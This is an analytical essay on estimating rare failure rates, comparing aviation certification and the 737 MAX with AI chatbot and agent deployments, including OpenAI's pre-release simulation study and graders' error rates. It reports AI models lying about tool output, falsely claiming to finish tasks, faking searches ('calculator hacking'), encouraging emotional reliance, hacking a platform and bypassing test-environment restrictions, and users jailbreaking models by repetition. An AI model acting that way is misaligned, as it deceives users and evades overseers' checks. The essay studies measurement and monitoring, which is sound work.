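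The faults that most often cause errors show up first, so the ones that remain are harder and harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Correcting a fault can also introduce a new one, and then the failure-free hours before the correction are only weak evidence that the system is reliable.

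Redundancy looks like a better way out. Suppose that three teams write three versions of a program, and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails with probability $p$ on a given input, independently of the others, the probability that at least two fail together is

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 3p^2$$

With $p$ at one in a million, this is three in a trillion. Engineers can establish the first number by testing and calculate the second from it. That calculation assumes that the programs fail independently, but people who write programs separately tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so when one version fails, another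 is more likely to fail too.

A test with no shared failures doesn't establish independence either. If each version failed once per 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in several billion hours. But even if the real rate were one shared failure per 10 million hours, there would be a 92% chance that none would occur in a 100-year test. Experiments of feasible length can therefore disprove independence but can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter.

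Looking back on the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that much faster computers now make far more testing possible through simulation. The results then depend on whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is right. They also reject a common reading of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system. Butler and Finelli themselves calculate that a program receiving only one input a day could complete the necessary tests in little more than a year if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control program receives ten or more inputs a second, which is why their argument is so strong for flight control.

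### What certification uses instead

Certification gets to one in a billion mainly by combining larger probabilities. An example in the FAA's guidance has a fault that stays hidden until a check every 1,000 hours. The fault occurs four times per million hours, so the probability that it is present just before a check is about 0.4%. A second failure, which would be catastrophic together with the first, has a probability of one in 4 million during a 2.5-hour flight. The product is one in a billion:

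$$(4\times10^{-6}\times1000)\times(10^{-7}\times2.5)=10^{-9}$$

Both failure rates can be measured from service data. Their product is so small only if the failures are independent, and the manufacturer has to argue for that separately. Engineers look at what else could cause both at once, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a leaking pipe or a mistake in maintenance. The FAA counts failures that nobody can show to be independent as a single failure, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The rule rightly requires the manufacturer to show independence, but it can't guarantee that the engineers have thought of every common cause.

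The example does not pass, despite its result, because a separate rule limits the probability of a hidden fault to one in 1,000 when one further failure would be catastrophic. The aircraft therefore needs more frequent checks or a better warning system. The FAA acknowledges that failure rates for components are seldom precise, and this rule protects against some of the resulting error in the calculation.

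Design mistakes, including those in software, have no failure rate in this calculation. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA relies on development assurance, a set of planned steps for finding errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The steps are more rigorous when the possible consequences are worse. They surely prevent many faults, but that doesn't establish how often faults get through. Even if all ten earlier projects had met their target, Laplace's rule would give the next one only a 92% chance of doing so, and in most cases nobody knows whether the earlier ones met it.

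Service history helps if an older system is close enough to the new one in design and use. The manufacturer has to list the differences and explain why the old record still applies. Littlewood and Strigini object that no one has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A new program may be written by the same people, with the same tools and for the same purpose as an old one, but differ in a line of code that determines whether it fails.

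The last assumption is that the crew responds correctly to warnings. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability that a crew will make a mistake. If the warning is recognisable and the required action doesn't overload the pilots, the analysis may assume the crew will take that action, which in effect sets their probability of failure to zero.

Littlewood and Strigini complained that regulators required aircraft software to have a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that it did, accepted a method that was not sufficient. Others have concluded from the same argument that regulators are right not to ask for a proof that nobody can give. The record of the past decade supports the regulators to some extent, since these methods have produced very safe fleets. But a good average is little evidence that the next new system won't be an exception.

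### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017 with new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It acted on the signal from a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and counter it with a procedure they already knew.

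On 29 October 2018, a false signal from the sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, a false signal did the same on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa, killing 157. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days. American investigators later found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the nose-down movement without the alarms that a faulty sensor also sets off.

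If the type had made half a million flights by then, or about 1.2 million flight hours, two crashes are 1.7 per million hours, 1,700 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Even the lower end of the 95% interval is 200 times the limit. But the limit for a major condition is ten per million hours, and the rate of false activations was probably well below that. MCAS could have met its numerical target and still caused both crashes. The mistake was in the choice of severity class, which the FAA describes as a qualitative judgement. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded a design with one sensor, however reliable.

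Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving the design unchanged. It forecast about 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, roughly one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix and pilots received a reminder of the procedure. At that average rate, the chance of another crash within the next 19 weeks was about 11%. But the forecast covered a future fleet of thousands of aircraft, and only a few hundred were flying, so the chance should have been much lower. The second crash is therefore good evidence that the forecast was too low.

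Counting accidents would not have revealed the problem any sooner. After one crash in half a million flights, the interval for the type's accident rate still included the average for all jets. After two crashes in the same number of flights, the interval was 0.5 to 14 hull losses per million flights, entirely above the recent world rate of 0.28. The investigation of the first crash was much more informative than the count, because it pointed to the sensor and the software within weeks.

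The type's current rate of 0.27 hull losses per million departures combines flights from before and after MCAS was corrected. The corrected software compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. Since the grounding, the type has made about 6.9 million departures without a hull loss, which gives an upper bound of 0.43 per million. This record is good but too short to show that the type is safer than the average jet. Converted to flight hours, the bound is about 180 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition, so confidence in the corrected software still depends on analysis.

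The FAA's 2024 guidance follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times more clearly. The assumption about pilots is now easier to see and challenge, but the FAA still has no probability to use instead.

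## What counts as one trial of an AI model

Aviation analysts count flights or flight hours and can convert one into the other using the average flight length. For AI models, a trial could be a message, a conversation, an agent run, a week of use by one person, or the whole life of a model generation (a newly trained model released under its own name or version number). These units differ so much in size that the same record can look safe in one and unsafe in another.

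### One record in five units

Suppose a company offers a model for 50 weeks and 10 million people use it each week. On average, each person sends 20 messages a week across five conversations. In one conversation in ten, the model works as an agent on the user's files. Over the 50 weeks, the agent deletes files that the user wanted to keep in 1,000 of these conversations, each with a different user.

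| Unit | Number in the record | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Conversation | 2.5 billion | 1 in 2.5 million |
| User-week | 500 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Agent run | 250 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Model generation | 1 | 1,000 failures in one generation |

These deletions are rarer per message than fatal accidents are per airline flight. But a person who uses the service for all 50 weeks has a one in 10,000 chance of losing files, so an employer with 10,000 such users should expect about one such loss. Both descriptions are correct. With 1,000 failures, the margin of error is 6% in each of the first four rows.

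The agent run is the best unit for measuring file deletions, because the model had no access to files in nine out of ten conversations. If people who only chat sent another 10 billion messages, the deletion rate per message would halve, but the agent would be no safer.

Runs also vary in length. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting the wrong file, a run of ten steps fails about once in 100,000 runs and a run of 1,000 steps about once in 1,000. The failure rate per run therefore rises as people give agents longer tasks, even if the agents are just as reliable at each step.

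Conversations are a better unit than messages when a failure develops over several answers, or when the model repeats the same mistake in each one. But conversations also vary in length, so a failure rate per conversation gives a one-line translation as much weight as an hour of tutoring. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyzed *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and found that they averaged 1.08 turns for creating an image and 1.35 for translation, and were longer for learning and advice.

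The choice of unit also affects sampling. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations and then one message from each, so a message in a 20-message conversation was a tenth as likely to be selected as one in a two-message conversation. The paper studied usage, but a failure rate measured this way would be too low if most failures happened late in long conversations, unless the calculation gave longer conversations more weight.

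Labelling whole conversations also needs care. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), labelled the intent of each user message in conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, then gave each conversation its most common label. That rule is reasonable for intent but would be a bad one for failures, because a conversation with one dangerous answer and nine harmless ones would be labelled harmless.

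A model generation is the natural unit for one trial when a flaw arises in training and affects every copy of the model. The record above contains only one generation, however many messages people sent to the model.

### Published volumes of use

The most detailed message counts are from 2025. Chatterji and colleagues found that people on ChatGPT's consumer plans sent nearly six times as many messages in June 2025 as in June 2024. By July 2025, 700 million people were each sending about 26 messages a week on average.

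OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the same number from an OpenAI executive in November (*OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据*, 2026). If each user sent 26 messages a week, that would be about 4.4 billion messages a day. This is an extrapolation, and the user count may include more than chat. When OpenAI announced its first billion active users in July, CTV News reported that the total also included Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and ChatGPT Work, which connects to other applications.

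Comparing companies is even harder. Google's Gemini app has a billion users a month, but monthly and weekly figures are not directly comparable, as the Polish broadcaster TVN24 points out in *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one.

The published figures for agents are less useful. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, but we cannot work out from this how many tasks they gave it. For software that calls its models directly, OpenAI publishes the number of tokens (fragments of words) that the models read and write. This was 6 billion a minute in October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and more than 15 billion a minute in April 2026 (ICT Business, *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*).

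That is about 22 trillion tokens a day. If all of it came from agents, it could be 220 million runs of 100,000 tokens each, or 2.2 million runs of 10 million tokens each. Nobody can work out a failure rate per run from this total, even with a complete list of failures.

### Models that last a year or two

The Airbus A320 family entered service in 1988, and airlines still fly it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it has deprecated (announced the retirement of) most of its models around a year after their release. The table gives dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and from OpenAI's list of shutdowns. The dates apply to software developers' access through the companies' own platforms. The starting dates come from the models' version names and can be slightly earlier than the release.

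| Model | Version date | Retirement | Lifetime in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 16 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 20 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
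| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 29 |

Some models disappear much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 Preview in February 2025, and VentureBeat reported that developers would lose access in mid-July. Models that stay available longer can still have a successor soon, as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, whose version dates are three months apart. Chatterji and colleagues also mention occasional updates to the models behind ChatGPT and to their standing instructions, so one name may cover several slightly different systems.

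At its 2025 volume, ChatGPT handles about a trillion messages a year. But some harms take longer than a year to appear, however many messages are sent. An agent may write a security flaw that attackers discover two years later. Bad pension advice may not harm the user until they retire.

Suppose that people use a model evenly over a lifetime of $L$ months, and that a harm becomes visible $T$ months after the message that caused it. If $T$ is shorter than $L$, the share of these harms that is visible before the model's retirement is

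$$1-\frac{T}{L}$$

For a model that lasts 12 months, the share of messages old enough at retirement to have revealed a harm is 92% if harms take one month to appear and 25% if they take nine months. If nobody has seen any harm by then, the rule of three applies only to the messages that are old enough, so a nine-month delay makes the upper bound four times as high as it would be with no delay. With a delay of a year or more, the record at retirement gives no upper bound.

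Emotional dependence on a chatbot may be a harm of this kind. When OpenAI announced that it would end developers' access to one version of GPT-4o, VentureBeat reported that one critic saw users' campaign to save the model as evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at catering to their preferences. This is weak evidence, since people also campaign for products that are merely good. But if the critic is right, it may be impossible to point to a single message that failed. Researchers would need to follow users for months or years, and many models are not available for that long.

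Late disclosure can add to the delay. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), OpenAI later admitted that its systems had bypassed the restrictions of their test environments in several other incidents. Anyone who counted the publicly known incidents before that admission would have got too low a number.

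Finding the cause of a plane crash can also take a long time, as it did after the EgyptAir crash of 2016. But airlines were still flying that type of aircraft, the A320, when the cause became clear, so the finding was useful. After a similar delay, an AI model would have been retired long before. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models when it retires them. It has promised to preserve the models' weights, the numbers learned in training, so it could still investigate an old model itself.

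### An average over different uses

The overall failure rate of a model is a weighted average. If a share $w_i$ of all messages belongs to use $i$, and that use has a failure rate $r_i$, the overall rate is

$$r=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

The shares of different kinds of messages can change quickly. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that work accounted for 47% of ChatGPT messages in June 2024 and 27% a year later, mainly because existing users changed their habits. If the model had been ten times as likely to fail on a work message as on any other, and neither rate had changed during the year, the overall failure rate would have fallen by a third without any improvement in the model. The number of failures would still have almost quadrupled, because people sent nearly six times as many messages.

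The example below has three kinds of use with invented rates.

| Use | Share of messages | Failures per million messages of this use | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 90% | 1 | 0.90 |
| Medical questions | 9.9% | 10 | 0.99 |
| Changes to hospital prescriptions | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| All uses | 100% | 2.89 | 2.89 |

The overall failure rate is about three per million, but the rate for prescriptions is nearly 350 times as high. If prescriptions replace some everyday questions and grow from 0.1% to 1% of messages, the overall rate rises to 11.9 per million. If the company then releases a safer model that halves the failure rate in every use, the overall rate is still 5.9 per million, twice the original rate.

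Suppose the hospital wants to know whether the failure rate for prescriptions is below one per million. By the rule of three, it would need 3 million prescription messages without a failure. It would take a random sample of 3 billion messages to include that many prescriptions, and someone would have to check every one of them. A random sample of 1.1 million messages would contain only about 1,100 prescriptions. Even at the true rate of 1,000 failures per million prescriptions, there is a one-in-three chance that the sample would contain no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 2,700 per million.

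Picking out the prescription messages first and checking only those takes far less work, provided there is a reliable way to recognise them. But this does not help if the use is too rare. If hospitals use the model to change 1,000 prescriptions a month, a 12-month lifetime provides 12,000 trials, and if none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 250 per million. Reaching 3 million trials at that rate would take 250 years. Airlines in regions with few flights have the same problem, but they can collect data for decades.

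A sample may also leave out the important use. Chatterji and colleagues studied only consumer plans, so a hospital with a business account would not appear in their data. They also excluded users who said they were under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and users who did not allow OpenAI to train on their messages. Each of these groups could have a different failure rate.

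Failure rates from different companies are averages over different mixtures of tasks. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, which they contrast with an earlier finding of 33% for work-related conversations with Claude. The gap is partly due to the first figure counting all messages and the second only conversations about work. But if the users really differ this much, two models that are equally reliable at each kind of task could have very different overall failure rates.

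The tasks people give agents are also changing. Axios reported that office workers made up about a fifth of Codex users and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. A failure rate measured mostly on programming tasks may soon be a poor guide to how often Codex fails when it works with contracts and spreadsheets.

### Users who look for failures

Nearly everyone on board an ordinary flight wants it to land safely, but some users of an AI model want it to fail, because they are seeking instructions for a weapon or because a company has hired them to find weaknesses.

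Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give a formula that helps to explain the difference. A query's elicitation probability $p_i$ is the probability that it produces a given bad output when someone submits it once. If people submit $n$ queries, the chance of at least one bad output is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For most queries from ordinary users, $p_i$ is practically zero. A user who is looking for a failure chooses queries with a high $p_i$ and can repeat them. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 1,000, a user who asks once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but the chance of at least one bad answer rises to 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. Angell and colleagues found that models that at first refuse a harmful request often comply if the researchers keep repeating it.

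The success rate of such users therefore depends on their patience, skill and knowledge as well as on the model. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse by people who don't change their approach in response to the model's answers. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest that data from a trial release can partly correct for a difference between the two, but not for changes over time. People who want a model to fail learn from each refusal, so their queries are especially likely to change.

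People who try to get forbidden answers also learn from each other. Suppose that 1,000 people each make 100 attempts to get a forbidden answer, and all of them fail. The upper bound on the success rate is three per 100,000 attempts. Then one person finds a wording that works half the time and posts it online. If the other 999 try it once each, they will succeed about 500 times, although the model has not changed. The bound was correct for the attempts people had been making, but the new attempts were not exchangeable with the earlier ones.

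An average over all traffic combines users who are looking for a particular failure with everyone else. If one message in 100,000 comes from such a user, and 1% of those messages produce the failure, the overall rate is one in 10 million. That rate would rise tenfold if ten times as many people started looking. Chatterji and colleagues' sample leaves out banned accounts, so it probably excludes many of the most determined of these users.

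When people deliberately try to obtain a forbidden answer from a model, hours of effort are a more informative unit than the number of messages. If ten experts each spend 40 hours trying without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 133 hours of work. This bound applies to people with similar skills, tools and methods, and only if the chance of success per hour does not rise as they keep trying, as it would for an expert who is gradually learning how the model responds.

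## Failure rates measured in deployed language models

The most detailed published failure rates for ordinary chatbot traffic are probably those in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that OpenAI released in June 2026. Before any user had tried a new model, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often it would fail. They then checked the forecasts against real use.

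### Replaying conversations with a new model

The researchers start with conversations that people had with the previous model. They pick a user's message at random and discard everything after it. The new model then writes the next answer, and a grader (a model or person) labels it as a failure or not. The forecast is the share of answers labeled as failures. After the release, the same grader labels a sample of the new model's real answers.

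The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded only the last answer in each conversation, so each trial is one answer. The sample excluded business accounts, the programming agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their data. The failure rates therefore apply to ordinary chat and are weak evidence of how often agents fail.

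The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered updated forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have fitted the updated forecasts to the results, but OpenAI did not have the updated forecasts when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

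### How close the forecasts came

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the study, reports that the median forecast across the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 failures per 100,000 answers, a typical forecast would have been 15 or 6.7. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

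| Failure | Forecast | Observed | Observed in GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 88.7 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 12.6 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Unsafe advice about self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

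Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two. However, the simplest forecast, that GPT-5.4 would fail exactly as often as GPT-5.2, also has a median error of about a factor of 1.5, calculated from the published rates. Its worst error is a factor of five.

The researchers had registered a formal version of this comparison, which scores each forecast by the probability it gave to the observed number of failures. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. If neither method were better, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three. An earlier version of the analysis had given the simulation a small average advantage. This became a small disadvantage when the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which it had mistakenly registered as 74 instead of 267.7.

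The simulation was more useful when a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories with changes that large, its prediction was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. For forbidden content, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes across three releases, which is the 92% that OpenAI reports. A standard test that uses prompts known to cause trouble got only 7 of the 13 right. The 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%, and only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. The simulation got the direction right for 8 of the 14 smaller changes, about as many as random guessing would.

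Mistakes about small changes do less harm, but nobody knows before the release which rates will change a lot. OpenAI acknowledges that if the method sometimes makes large errors, a company can't be sure whether a forecast of a sharp increase is correct.

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would fall to about a sixth of its rate in GPT-5.2. Instead, it became three times more common, at 21 times the forecast rate. Chance does not explain the error, because the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases in 200,000 replays, and the upper limit for three cases is 4.4 per 100,000.

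To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the failure rates seen in real use, but most of the large errors remained. They suspect that they ran the model through different software from what ChatGPT users get, and they say they have since fixed this. The change in what people asked accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

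Failure rates also varied while a model was in use, and in a typical category they varied more from week to week than they changed between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions. Assuming a constant failure rate therefore works poorly here, and a forecast based on last month's conversations is likely to be better than one based on a whole deployment.

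A forecast failure rate can also match the measured rate when both are wrong, because the same grader produced both. A grader that misses half of all fabricated facts would halve both rates, and they would match just as well.

### The limit of one in 200,000

OpenAI says that the method, as used in these experiments, cannot measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain the number, but the study had roughly 200,000 conversations from each earlier model. A failure that occurs once in 200,000 conversations would appear once on average in a sample that size, and often not at all. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, it would need a rate of at least about one in 67,000. So one in 200,000 is roughly the rate at which failures start to appear in the sample, and a failure must be much more common before its rate can be measured.

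The researchers set a stricter threshold for kinds of failure that nobody had thought to look for. They predicted that no new kind of misconduct would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. To derive this threshold, they assumed that their audit would recognise any new kind that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 sampled conversations. They also assumed that there would be at most ten new kinds, and they accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is the rate at which a new kind has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer. If $\lambda$ is the expected number of appearances,

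$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}=0.005$$

The solution is $\lambda\approx 20$, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000.

The audit found no new kind of misconduct in GPT-5.4's conversations, but this supports the prediction only if the audit is as good as the researchers assumed. If it detected only one case in five, a new kind of misconduct would have to appear about 100 times for the audit to detect 20 cases, and the threshold would rise to one in 7,000. The evidence that the audit works is a retrospective test, which showed that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited.

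Airlines have one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights. OpenAI's limit of one in 200,000 is 28 times that rate, and the threshold for new kinds of failure is 160 times the airline rate. A bad answer is usually far less serious than a crash, so this compares only how rare a failure each record can reveal.

A shortage of messages does not explain the difference. In July 2025, ChatGPT received 700,000 messages every 24 seconds. If one answer in 5.6 million failed, about 174 million answers would contain 31 failures, the same number as in the airlines' five-year record. ChatGPT would produce that many answers in 100 minutes at its July 2025 volume.

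But finding the 31 failures requires a grader to read all 174 million answers, because a fabricated fact is much easier to overlook than a plane crash. If a reasoning model checks separately for each of 20 kinds of failure, it has to do about 3.5 billion readings. A company with enough computers could do this, but the result would be useless if the grader were wrong too often.

### When false alarms outnumber failures

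A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity $s$ is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of acceptable answers that it correctly leaves alone. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the share of all answers that it flags is

$$p=s\,\theta+(1-c)(1-\theta)$$

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI graders:

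$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

If one answer in a million is a failure and the grader catches 90% of failures, a billion answers contain 1,000 failures, of which the grader flags 900. The table shows how much the results depend on the grader's false alarm rate.

| False alarms among acceptable answers | Number of false alarms | Share of flags that are real failures | Flagged answers per million |
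|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 8% | 10.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 47% | 1.9 |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 99% | 0.9 |

In the first row, the uncorrected rate is a thousand times too high. The correction recovers the right answer if we know the specificity exactly:

$$\theta=\frac{0.001000899+0.999-1}{0.9+0.999-1}=\frac{0.000000899}{0.899}=10^{-6}$$

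If we assume a specificity of 99.91% instead of 99.90%, the same formula gives 112 failures per million. If we assume 99.89%, it gives minus 110 per million, which is impossible. To know the false-alarm rate to within one in a million, people would have to check about 3.8 billion acceptable answers by hand.

Published calibrations are much smaller than that. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The grader flagged 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, so its estimated specificity is 96.8%. When it flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the corrected rate would be negative, and the paper sets it to zero. With only three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. To account for this kind of uncertainty, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge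 Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval for the corrected estimate, but for a rare failure, a correctly computed interval would usually start at zero.

OpenAI's graders must do much better than this on ordinary traffic. They flagged unsafe advice about self-harm in only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 answers, so even if every flag were wrong, false alarms would occur in only about one answer in 27,000. But if only one answer in a million really contained such advice, there could still be up to 37 false alarms for each failure.

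Having people check what the grader flags takes much less work than relying on the formula. In the first row of the table, about one flag in 1,100 is a real failure. Checking a random sample of 111,000 flags would turn up about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate of caught failures with a standard error of 10%. A second grader could reduce the work further, but only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first. Aircraft designers have the same problem with separately written programs. In OpenAI's LASER system, simple classifiers help choose which conversations a reasoning model examines. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a similar combination to track forbidden content daily, but its intervals for rare violations are wide unless it pools the data over a week.

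Checking the grader's flags doesn't reveal the failures it misses. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and it flagged nothing in one set of conversations that contained failures. The correction doesn't help there, because a perfect agent would also produce zero flags.

Measuring a grader's sensitivity requires a supply of known failures, and rare ones are hard to collect. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) tested graders on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which contained far more failures than ordinary traffic. Newer grader models found more of the failures than older ones. This is good evidence that graders are improving, but their sensitivity to these failures may not carry over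 to failures nobody has imagined, or to the next model they grade. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the grader makes the same errors with each of them. That assumption would fail if the next model were better at sounding plausible.

### Users in distress

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT's users show signs of serious distress.

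| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With 700 million weekly users, 0.07% is about 490,000 people a week. These are rates of distress, which people also expressed before chatbots existed, so the table does not show how often ChatGPT failed or did harm.

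OpenAI gives no confidence intervals and warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. With rounding alone, a reported 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. The company compares measuring these rates to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% for suicide and self-harm and by about 80% for emotional reliance. It did not publish the rates before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsatisfactory answers remain. The updated model gave satisfactory answers in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the other 9% is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

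Clinicians who judged the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. This disagreement about what counts as a failure limits how accurate any grader of these answers can be.

These estimates cannot be combined into a ratio with the later ones for GPT-5.4, because the definitions, models and samples differ, even though both sets come from the same company and appear to concern the same thing. In the earlier estimates, 0.03% of messages, or 30 in 100,000, showed heightened attachment. In the simulation study, graders found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32 of 100,000 answers. Taken literally, these rates would mean that the model encouraged reliance more often than users showed any sign of it.

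### Conversations that distort a user's beliefs

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports rates with confidence intervals, based on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The study looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions to the model. A smaller model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

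Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, a model might confirm a user's belief in a conspiracy against them. This rate measures only the potential for harm. Signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted on one appeared in about 720 conversations, or 0.048%, with a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval is almost exactly as wide as chance alone would produce for a count of 720.

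The grader's errors could easily be larger than that. The first model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe problems. If it also missed a tenth of those in which a user adopted a false belief, the true rate would be 0.053%, just above the top of the interval. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of those given by people. But "moderate" and "severe" are one step apart, so this agreement is little evidence that the severe rate is accurate. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates, which the narrow intervals could lead readers to do.

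The researchers found no conversation in which a user had clearly made a moral judgement against their own values because of Claude. If they could detect every such case, the rule of three would put the rate below one in 500,000. But someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so, and the researchers could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so finding no cases does not give a useful upper bound on the rate.

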